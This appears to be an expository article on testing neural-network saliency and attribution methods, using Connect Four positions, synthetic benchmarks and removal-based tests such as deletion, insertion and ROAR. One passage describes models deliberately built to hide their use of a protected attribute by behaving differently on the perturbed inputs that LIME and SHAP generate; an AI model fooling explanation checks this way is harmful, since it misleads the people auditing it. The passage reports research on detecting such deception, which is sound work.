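# Testing saliency and attribution methods in board games with a known data distribution

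## Saliency maps and the game of Connect Four

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to one of the network's outputs. If the input is a photograph and the output is the label "gazelle", the map has a score for every pixel, and software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers also call the scores attributions, and the procedures that compute them saliency methods or attribution methods. A neural network turns input into output through a long chain of sums and simple functions, using weights (often millions of them) learned in training. People want saliency maps because reading those weights one at a time explains very little, while a picture of the pixels that mattered is at least something a person can check.

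The computation that produces a saliency map can go wrong, though. A heatmap that highlights the gazelle's head looks convincing even if the network relied on the grass. This is hard to check with photographs because nobody has an independent record of which pixels determined the label. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) studies the problem in Connect Four, where the rules determine what a good move depends on and a program can generate as many positions as needed.

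### The game and a network that plays it

In Connect Four, two players, here red and blue, take turns dropping pieces of their colour into an upright grid seven columns wide and six rows high. Each piece falls to the lowest free square in its column. The first player to get four of their pieces in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. If the board fills up without such a line, the game is a draw. A game lasts between seven and 42 moves. It involves no chance or hidden information, and a first player who makes no mistakes can always force a win.

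In the following position (R for red, B for blue) it is red's turn.

```
row 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3   .  .  .  R  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  B  B  B  .  .
row 1   .  B  R  R  R  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Red wins by playing column 6, where the piece lands on the bottom row beside three other red pieces. If red had no winning move, it would need to play column 2 to stop blue from completing four in a row on the second row.

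A saliency map for the move in column 6 scores each of the eight pieces. The three red pieces on the bottom row make the move a win, so one would expect a good map to rank them at the top and the lone red piece in row 3 well below them. It is less clear where the blue row should rank. It has nothing to do with why column 6 wins, but a network could still have used it, for instance as a sign that the game is about to end.

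In the study by Wäldchen and colleagues, the scores apply to colour features, each of which is the information about which player owns a given piece. Hiding a colour feature can leave the piece itself visible, like a grey disc, so a player still knows which columns have room.

The network used by Wäldchen and colleagues takes the board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark red's pieces, blue's pieces and the free squares, for 126 numbers in all. It outputs a policy and a value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines both for programs that learn from the rewards their actions bring. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for every possible action. A value function estimates the total reward to expect from a state onward if the program keeps following its policy. In Connect Four, the policy output is seven probabilities, one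 per column, and the value output is a single number between −1 (a sure loss) and 1 (a sure win). For the position above, a strong network might give column 6 a probability of 0.97 and the position a value close to 1. A saliency method can explain either output. Wäldchen and colleagues mostly explain the policy because it picks the moves, while the value output is used only in training.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

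They sort saliency methods by mechanism into three groups, which can be called local linear approximation, modified backpropagation and partial input. Methods in different groups are sometimes meant to compute the same quantity.

Local linear approximation explains a neural network's output by approximating the network with a linear function close to a given input. Linear functions are easy to interpret because their output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weights show how much each input counts. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) finds the weights by taking the derivative of the output with respect to every input number, and uses the size of each derivative as the score in a gradient map. A single backward pass yields all the derivatives, so the method takes very little compute. In the position above, the map shows how fast the probability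 of column 6 would change if the 1 that stands for the red piece in column 3 became slightly larger or smaller.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this may be because the derivatives fluctuate sharply even between images that a person cannot tell apart. The paper's method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. The averaged map changed little beyond about 50 copies.

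LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no derivatives or other access to the inside of the network. It switches off random selections of the input's parts (words in a text, patches in an image), records the network's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting samples near the original input more heavily. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss LIME but did not include it in their Connect Four tournament.

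Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. Modified backpropagation methods follow the same route but change the rule for what is passed back. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such method, Guided Backpropagation, which changes the rule at rectified linear units. These neurons pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero for a negative one. An ordinary gradient stops at a unit whose sum was negative, and Guided Backpropagation also stops any negative signal travelling back through these units. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues say they do not show a true gradient.

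Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output score among its neurons, working backwards layer by layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a basic rule that divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. A neuron whose contribution reduced the size of the sum gets a share of the opposite sign. The total stays the same from layer to layer, but many different rules meet that requirement, including some plainly unreasonable ones, and the choice among them was at first a matter of judgement. The Connect Four study uses a variant called LRP-ε, which adds a small term to keep the division stable when contributions nearly cancel.

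*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduces DeepTaylor, a method meant to derive the sharing rules instead of choosing them. For each neuron, DeepTaylor looks for a nearby point where the neuron's relevance would be zero. It then divides the relevance among the inputs according to how far each one is from its value at that point and how strongly the relevance responds to it. One of the resulting rules is a special case of LRP. The scores are never negative, so a DeepTaylor map cannot mark a piece as evidence against a move.

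*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced DeepSHAP, the last method in this group. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to the actual input with its response to a neutral reference input and propagates the differences back to the input features. DeepSHAP sets the backward multipliers so that the result approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what a feature adds over all the orders in which features can be revealed. The result is approximate because DeepLIFT matches Shapley values only if the input features are independent of one another and the network is linear, and neither condition holds for a network that plays Connect Four.

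Partial-input methods reveal some input features to a network, hide the rest and record the output. Wäldchen and colleagues use this approach both to estimate Shapley values directly and to search for a small sufficient set, meaning a few features that by themselves preserve the network's output. Both procedures make sense only if the network's output on a partly hidden input is meaningful, which depends on what inputs the network was trained on.

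### Boards that a game can produce

The data distribution is the probability of each input in the setting that a network's training covers. For a Connect Four network, it is how often each position occurs in games. The empty board occurs in every game, while most of the possible crowded boards almost never occur. An input is off-manifold if the data distribution never or almost never produces it, and on-manifold otherwise.

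The word "manifold" comes from geometry. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) picture each input as a point in a space with one axis per feature. If a few underlying causes generate all the features, the points lie close to a thin surface within that space. This surface is the manifold. Board positions do not form a smooth surface, so in Connect Four "manifold" refers loosely to the set of positions that can be reached in play.

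The position above is on-manifold because it can be reached by playing columns 4, 4, 4, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5 in turn, with red starting (blue's last move was a blunder). If the red piece in row 3 were moved to row 5, leaving the two squares below it empty, no game could produce the board, because pieces fall. A board with nine red pieces and two blue ones is also impossible, since the players alternate and their counts never differ by more than one. This error is harder to notice because every piece may be properly supported, so the pieces have to be counted to find it.

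Off-manifold inputs matter because training shapes a network's output only on the inputs that occur in training, so its output on other inputs is arbitrary. Frye and colleagues describe a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" when an explanation relies on such outputs, and saliency methods run into it easily. For example, SmoothGrad adds noise that can turn a red piece into 0.93 of a red piece. Even a plain gradient measures how the output responds to fractional changes in a piece, which never occur in Connect Four.

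### Revealing the pieces a few at a time

A characteristic function, usually written v, gives an output for every subset S of revealed features. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a team S would earn without the other players.

Suppose all eight colours in the position above are hidden, and the only features we consider are the colours of the bottom-row pieces in columns 3, 4 and 5. Let v(S) be the probability the network assigns to column 6 when it receives only the colours in S. In this invented example, v is 0.15 with no colour revealed, which is about the same as a random choice among seven columns. It is 0.20 with any one of the three colours, 0.40 with any two, and 0.95 with all three. These values cover all eight subsets of the three features, so they fully define the characteristic function. Revealing the colour of the piece in column 3 adds 0.05 if nothing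 else is visible and 0.55 if the other two colours are already known. Shapley values average over such cases to measure how much the piece mattered. With all eight colours as features, there would be 256 subsets.

An ordinary network does not come with a characteristic function because it needs a complete input, so someone has to choose values for the hidden features. Frye and colleagues compare two ways of choosing them. The common one draws the hidden features from the data without regard to the revealed ones. The other draws them from the data given the revealed ones, so that v(S) is the network's average output over realistic inputs that agree with the actual input on S.

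Connect Four illustrates the difference. Suppose only the colour of the red piece in column 3 is hidden. Borrowing a colour from an unrelated game will sometimes make the piece blue, giving three red pieces and five blue ones, which the rules don't allow. Four blue pieces and three red ones are visible and it is red's turn, so the missing piece must be red. On the manifold, hiding its colour therefore removes no information. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two ways of filling in agree only when the features are independent. For most real data, nobody knows the probabilities that on-manifold filling requires. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid filling in altogether by training players on boards with some colours hidden, so that the network's own output on a partial board can serve as v(S).

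### Which map to believe

Saliency methods often disagree, so the choice between them matters. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features and 0 no relation. Wäldchen and colleagues show how such a difference can affect play in a single game. Their network had dropped a piece into column 2 to block an opponent's win. They then gave it only the half of the colours that a saliency method had ranked highest. With LRP's selection or a random one, the network chose another column and left the win open, while with the other methods' selections it still blocked the win.

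For years researchers compared saliency maps mostly by eye. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, and looked instead at whether the highlights stayed on the object. This rewards maps that match what a person would have looked at, but the network may have used something else. Sarpong and Commey raise the deeper objection that asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each measures importance relative to its own assumptions. A board game only partly answers this objection. Its rules determine which boards are possible, and a suitably trained network determines what a hidden colour means, so the analyst no longer has to choose some of the assumptions. The task is then to find out which ranking is true of a network that plays Connect Four when several saliency methods rank the same pieces differently.

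## Deciding what counts as a correct explanation

Scoring a saliency map requires a reference to compare it with. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between the features responsible for the correct label and the features that influence the model's prediction. Task truth is the set of features that determine the correct answer under the rules of the task. Model truth is the set of features that determine a particular network's output, whether or not that output is correct. These sets can differ, so evaluators have to choose one before scoring a map, which can match task truth without matching model truth.

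### A right move for the wrong reason

In the Connect Four position from the previous section, the task truth for red's winning move in column 6 is the three red pieces on the bottom row. Suppose a network learned the game against a single opponent who likes to drop pieces on top of red's. In those games, three red pieces in columns 3 to 5 of the bottom row nearly always had three blue pieces just above them, and the network learned to play column 6 whenever those blue pieces are present. It finds the winning move, but its model truth is the three blue pieces.

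If one saliency method highlights the red row and another highlights the blue row, the red map gets full marks against task truth and the blue map gets full marks against model truth. More games against the same opponent would not help to tell the two cues apart, since they occur together. That takes a board with only one of them:

```
row 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
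row 3   .  .  .  R  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  B  B  B  .  .
row 1   .  R  R  R  B  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

This board differs from the earlier position only in the bottom row, and it can arise in play (columns 4, 4, 4, 5, 3, 3, 2 and 5, with red starting). Red can now win by playing column 1. The network responds to its three blue pieces by playing column 6, and blue then completes a row of four by playing column 2. Unlike the red map, the blue map would have given some warning of this mistake. Someone who wants to know how the network will behave on new boards therefore needs model truth. Task truth is much easier to obtain because it requires no knowledge of the network, and many benchmarks use it as a stand-in.

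Something similar happens with trained image classifiers. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained networks to recognise objects pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often with every background, three saliency methods placed 94% to 96% of their attribution inside the object for a convolutional network. When some objects appeared more often with specific backgrounds, the share fell to 50% to 53%. Average test accuracy was 86% in the balanced case and about 92% in the imbalanced one, though it varied widely between training runs. The network had probably learned to use the background. If so, the attribution outside the object was correct, and a benchmark based on task truth would have counted it as error.

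### When a map looks wrong

When a saliency map differs from the expected answer, the evaluator can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the method misdescribed the network or correctly described a network that relied on something unexpected. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. An evaluator who expects the red row will wrongly penalize a method for highlighting the blue row if the network did rely on the blue row. An evaluator can also wrongly reward a method. One that always highlights the longest line of the player to move would get full marks in the first position, even though it does not use the network at all.

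Akhavan Rahnama sorts evaluations into five families and finds the blame problem in four of them: tests that delete or perturb features, synthetic data with planted answers, tests that scramble the network's weights, and comparisons with human judgement. The fifth family takes its reference scores from a model simple enough to interpret directly, such as logistic regression. The evaluator knows what the model computes, so any error in the explanation must come from the method. But people want saliency maps for networks that nobody can interpret directly, and a method that explains logistic regression well may still fail on those.

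Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, measured how much the network can affect a method's score. They trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest x-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the inner layers of a convolutional network. Radiologists had outlined the relevant region in each image. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the hit rate (how often the map's highest point falls inside the outline) was 0.11. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the network to move the heatmaps into the outlines and another to move them out. The hit rate rose to 0.58 in the first copy and fell to 0.03 in the second, while the networks' predictive performance stayed between 0.83 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The fine-tuning acted directly on the Grad-CAM maps, so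 the maps may have changed more than what the networks actually relied on. Still, the same method would have scored as poor or fairly good on a benchmark, depending on which network the benchmark used.

A simple precaution is to count only the inputs that the network gets right. Katakam (2026) does this in *AGOP-IxG* because a network may reach a wrong answer through features other than those that determine the right one. The networks in that paper's tabular benchmark classified between 84% and 92% of the test cases correctly. This precaution removes some doubtful cases, but it would not have removed the network that plays column 6, whose answer in the first position was correct.

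The blame problem gets worse when people supply the expected answer. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually relies on, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier that learns to detect a small cross because every positive training image has one at the bottom. A map that highlights the cross is faithful, but a doctor would reject it and would probably prefer an unfaithful map that highlights the tumour.

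People can also be wrong about the task. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network may use statistical patterns unknown to experts, who may then reject a correct explanation. Benchmarks in which people mark the important parts of the input, as researchers have done with chess puzzles, must account for both kinds of error. Yet informal judgement is still common. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, of which one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence and one in seven included a user study.

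### Known data and known networks

Researchers can avoid some of this by generating the data themselves. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a collection of datasets with known distributions, including the multivariate Gaussian. The Gaussian is convenient because knowing some of the features gives the exact distribution of the rest. If two jointly Gaussian features x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ, then x₁ has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ² once x₂ is known. With ρ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2, x₁ has mean 1 and variance 0.75. On-manifold filling needs these conditional distributions. Because they are known, a program can compute the characteristic function v(S) for every subset S of features and derive reference Shapley values from it.

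Liu and colleagues trained a small network on data in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, then correlated each method's scores with the reference Shapley values. SHAPR, which approximates Shapley values when features depend on each other, had a correlation of 0.93. The more common SHAP, which assumes independence, had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for LIME and 0.00 for random scores. But the ranking depended on the measure. A method called breakDown had the worst correlation (−0.13) and the best result on a measure of whether features have growing effects when added in order of importance.

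A high correlation with the reference values means that a method approximates on-manifold Shapley values well, but the method may not find the features the network uses. Suppose a model outputs x₁ whatever the value of x₂, and let ρ = 0.5, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. With neither feature revealed, the expected output is 0. Revealing x₁ raises it to 1. Revealing only x₂ also raises it to 1, because x₁ then has an expected value of 1. Revealing both leaves it at 1. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, even though x₂ has no effect on the output.

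If the program instead fills in missing features as though they were independent of the known ones, x₁ gets the full 1 and x₂ gets 0. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues describe independent filling as "true to the model" and conditional filling as "true to the data". They recommend the independent version for explaining why a model denied someone a loan and the conditional version for studying which genes affect the response to a drug. XAI-Bench can compute either, so the evaluator still has to decide which to treat as correct. Liu and colleagues also expect a gap between synthetic and real data, even where they fitted the synthetic features to a real dataset.

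Even when researchers generate the data themselves, they may not know what a network learns from it. In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network does one known thing. They compare this to unit tests in software, which check one small piece of behaviour at a time. In one of their networks, some features cancel others, as might happen in a medical model where a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. On this network, DeepLIFT and two gradient-based methods had a mean squared error of 0.175, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.055. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the cancellation, which sets gradients in the hidden layer to zero, so methods that rely on gradients assign nothing to either of the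 conflicting features. The sampling method also tries combinations in which only one of the two is present.

A hand-built network can also expose faulty software. In another test, some features had no influence on the output. A perfect method would have had an error of 0, but DeepLIFT averaged 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular library of saliency methods, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. Once they corrected the step, the error fell to 0. On a trained network for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so the fault would probably have escaped notice.

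Hand-built networks provide this certainty, but attribution methods may fail on them in ways that they don't on trained networks. On trained networks for the cancellation task, the three methods that had erred by 0.175 erred by only 0.06 to 0.11. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients vanish. Their expected scores also depend on a baseline, usually zero, that stands for the absence of a feature. Even someone who knows every weight in a network therefore has to define what it means for a feature to be missing before working out the correct scores.

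### Planted shapes and removed parts

For images, Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, placed on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Shapes of all six classes appear on the same range of backgrounds, so the background cannot help predict the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on images with new backgrounds. The researchers concluded that the networks must be using the shapes, and took the outline of each shape as the correct map.

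These outlines were used mainly to judge other measures of map quality, such as deletion tests. Average Drop, a widely used measure, agreed least with the outlines, which is unsurprising because a map that marks every pixel as fully important gets a perfect Average Drop.

The design rules out the background as a cue, but it doesn't determine which part of the shape a network uses. A network may well tell a triangle from a square by one corner. Domeniconi and colleagues compare a map with the outline by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. A map with its weight spread evenly over a fraction p of the shape, and none elsewhere, has a similarity of √p. If the network relies on a tenth of the shape's pixels, a map that correctly shows this scores 0.32. A map that covers the whole shape and an equally large area of background scores 0.71, although the background is certainly irrelevant.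 Planted shapes can therefore show that a method highlights the wrong region, but they should not be used to choose between methods that highlight different parts of the shape.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead take their reference scores from the network's own behaviour. They remove one component of the input and record how much the output changes:

g = f(x) − f(x without the component)

Here f is the network's output, x is the input and g is the component's true importance. The approach comes from FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of artificial birds made of a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. Its training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is still within the training distribution. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because g describes its actual behavior. One network in the study, which classified bird outlines converted into sequences of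 numbers, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63 out of 1.

With black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, no method came close to the reference scores. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scored highest on a measure of overlap, at 0.38 out of 1. LIME had the lowest overlap, 0.29, but was best at separating important pixels from unimportant ones (0.93, where a random map gets 0.5). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME first cutting the image into regions, which helps it find the bird but not the part of the bird that matters.

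In the test with tabular data, the gradient had an overlap of 0.98, ahead of 0.78 for the next best method. This result is partly due to the choice of intervention. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers it by one step. The change in output after such a small step is almost exactly 0.01 times the derivative, and a gradient map shows that derivative. With a different intervention, such as setting the feature to zero, another method might have scored highest.

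Removing one component at a time also misses how components work together. In the invented example from the previous section, hiding any one of the three bottom-row colours lowers the probability of column 6 from 0.95 to 0.40, so each piece gets a score of 0.55. The three scores add up to 1.65, about twice the 0.80 that the three colours together add to the probability. Shapley values would give each piece about 0.27. Both methods rank the pieces in the same order here, but their rankings can differ. If a move completes both a row and a diagonal, it still completes one of them when any one piece is hidden, so a network that plays by the rules would still choose it. Every piece would get a score near zero, even though the two lines are the whole reason for the move.

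### Objections to scoring against a known answer

Rawal and colleagues reject most comparisons with a fixed ground truth. Image benchmarks often mark the same region as correct for every model, which is unfair to a method if the model being tested ignores that region. The problem with linear-model benchmarks is that they usually treat the model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every input. Many of them also compare only the order and signs of the scores. An explanation then gets the same mark for a model with coefficients 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, as for one with 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

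Baer (2026) gives the usual reply in *xaitimesynth*, which presents a tool for generating synthetic time series. If the planted pattern is the only thing that distinguishes the classes and the network is highly accurate, the network probably uses the pattern. Baer adds that this reasoning fails if the generator accidentally leaves other differences between the classes, such as a different average signal, because the network may learn those instead. For the shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues, the reply is convincing about the background. It doesn't help with the network that plays column 6, because that network's training games contained two cues that predicted the same move.

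Rawal and colleagues propose a method, AXE, that evaluates explanations without ground truth. It is based on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict the model's output. For each input, AXE keeps only the few features that the explanation ranks highest. It then finds the real data points most similar in those features and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original input. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right. AXE never uses the model's output on artificial inputs, so the model's behaviour off the manifold cannot affect the score.

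AXE was tested on models designed to hide their use of a protected attribute such as race. The models based their decisions on that attribute but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that these methods would rank a harmless attribute highest. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored correct explanations higher than misleading ones. Two measures that perturb the input failed to do so in three and seven of the comparisons, respectively. For one model trained on German credit data, AXE gave a score of 1.00 to explanations that named the protected attribute and 0.68 to those that named the harmless one.

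But AXE has trouble telling apart features that occur together. In the training games of the network that plays column 6, boards that match the current one in the three blue pieces nearly always match it in the three red pieces too, and the network played column 6 on almost all of them. Both maps would therefore get a nearly perfect score, as they would under any measure that uses only boards from those games. To separate the cues, an evaluator needs boards like the second one above, which is legal but off-manifold for this network, so the network's output on it may be arbitrary. It is safer to train a network on more varied games, in which each cue also appears without the other.

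Haufe and colleagues make the more basic objection that researchers build and test explanation methods without first saying what problem the methods should solve. Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps a model interpret another feature. Suppose a model has to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model recovers Y exactly by adding the two features with equal weight. Someone who sees the equal weights might wrongly conclude that X₂ is as informative about Y as X₁. A more realistic case is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model corrects for the patient's age.

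Whether the model "uses" X₂ depends on what one means. If X₂ changes in the real world, X₁ changes with it and the model's output stays the same. If an evaluator changes only the number entered for X₂, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues want methods to have what they call the statistical association property, which means marking a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer. Gradients, LRP, DeepTaylor, LIME and SHAP all lack this property. So do the weights of a linear model, which is a problem for Akhavan Rahnama's preference for models that people can read. The disagreement is largely about whether to judge an explanation by the model's behavior or by the features' relationship to Y. A method that marks X₂ as important describes the model correctly and misleads only readers who want to learn about Y.

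The property excludes features that matter only in combination with others. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when two fair coins show the same side. Neither coin alone is associated with the answer, so any method that marked a coin as important would count as wrong under the definition, even though the two coins together determine the answer. Pieces in a board game also tend to matter in combination. This objection does not affect the more general advice of Haufe and colleagues, which is to find out what the users of an explanation need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

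### What a game adds

Connect Four can supply both kinds of truth. For task truth, a program checks the 69 possible lines of four and finds those that a winning move completes. The other pieces in those lines are the deciding pieces, so nobody has to mark them by hand. This works only when a move wins immediately. In a quiet midgame position, the rules still determine which moves are best, but the reason may lie in thousands of possible continuations rather than a short list of pieces.

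Model truth depends on how the network was trained. Wäldchen and colleagues trained their players on partly hidden boards, much as FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in its training data. This makes it possible to ask which colours the network has to see to choose the same move, a precise question of the kind Haufe and colleagues call for. Answering it exactly can take a lot of computation, since a full board has 42 pieces and therefore about 4.4 trillion subsets of colours.

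A game also makes it easier to check whether task truth is a good approximation of model truth. A program can generate any number of positions with the red row but not the blue row, or the blue but not the red, and use some for training and the rest for testing. If the network finds the winning column in nearly all the test positions, it can't be relying on the blue row alone, and a map that highlights only the blue row is probably wrong. The network may still combine the deciding pieces with other cues, so the test doesn't prove that it uses exactly those pieces. The result also applies only to the network tested, since a network trained with hidden colours may choose its moves differently from one that has always seen the whole board. Similarly, a saliency method that works on a few dozen discrete pieces may do worse on a photograph with a million pixels.

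## Why removing parts of an input is an unreliable test

Nobody has a list of the correct pixels for an ordinary image classifier, so planted shapes and hand-set weights can't be used to test its saliency maps. Researchers usually hide the pixels that a map ranks highest and check how far the network's output falls. This test needs no human labels and works for any network. But most of the images it produces are off-manifold, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall for reasons that have little to do with the map.

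### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the deletion test its usual form:

1. Compute a saliency map for the class the network predicts, and rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Replace the pixels with a constant value such as grey, a few at a time and in that order, and record the probability of the class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed.
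4. Measure the area under the curve. A low area is good, because it means that the probability fell early.

The insertion test instead starts from a fully hidden image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that do not depend on human opinion. For example, if a network recognises a car by the road under it, a map that highlights the road should score well on the deletion test.

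In the invented Connect Four example from the first section, the probability of column 6 depends only on how many of the three bottom-row colours the network sees. We also include the colour of the lone red piece in row 3 and assume that it never changes the output. One map ranks the bottom row first, and another ranks the lone piece first.

| Colours removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
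| Bottom row first | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| Lone piece first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.525 |

The deletion test correctly ranks the first map higher, as does the insertion test, where the two areas swap. However, the example assumes that the network can interpret a hidden colour. An ordinary image classifier can't, because every pixel must have a value, so whoever runs the test has to choose one for each hidden pixel.

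Petsiuk and colleagues knew that the choice of what replaces the missing pixels matters. If the restored region is oval and the rest of the canvas is a flat colour, a classifier may classify the image as a balloon. For insertion they therefore started from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges and gave every method a higher score. For deletion they kept the constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

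*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is more trustworthy than insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. It also notes that insertion gives better results to maps that spread their scores widely, which may be why different methods do best on the two tests. But deletion also ends at a blank image, so its advantage is limited to the first few steps.

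### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently held most of the information needed, so the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

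Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which hides the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the map is good, the new network should be less accurate. They checked this method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon began to fall, which wrongly suggested that the ranking had some merit. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

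In ROAR's tests on real photographs, gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. But a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random.

Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but the score then comes from a different network than the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore says more about which features matter in the dataset than about any one model. For example, if someone hides the blue row from the network that plays column 6 because of three blue pieces, and then retrains, the new network can learn the red row that nearly always came with the blue one and play just as well. ROAR would then give a poor score to the map that correctly described the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may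 not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is why they remove several fractions of the pixels.

ROAR also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished saliency maps and scored them again. The blurred map got the better ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. This is probably because blurring joins scattered pixels into patches, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, so hiding a patch removes more information than hiding scattered pixels. Retrained networks classified 71% of bird photographs correctly when Song and colleagues hid a random half of the pixels in each, but only 28% when they hid a single random rectangle of the same size.

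### The bird's head

If the score depends partly on how a network responds to strange images, a method can do well by finding images that produce the right output. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) describes a method that searches directly for a high score of this kind. In the paper's example, Alice has a picture that a network labels "monkey", and may send Bob only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and gives the result to the same network. Alice should send the pixels that best preserve the label.

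In mathematical terms, the method looks for a mask s, with a number between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep) for every pixel, that minimises the distortion

D(s) = E[(f(x) − f(s·x + (1 − s)·n))²]

Here x is the image, n is random noise, f is the network's score for the class, and E is the average over the noise. The numbers in s can add up to at most k, which limits how much of the image the mask can keep. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation procedure suited to such limits, searches for the mask. Macdonald and colleagues then evaluated the masks with a test similar to the insertion test, which keeps more and more of the top-ranked pixels and randomises the rest. On handwritten digits and photographs, their masks clearly outperformed LRP, LIME, SHAP and several other methods.

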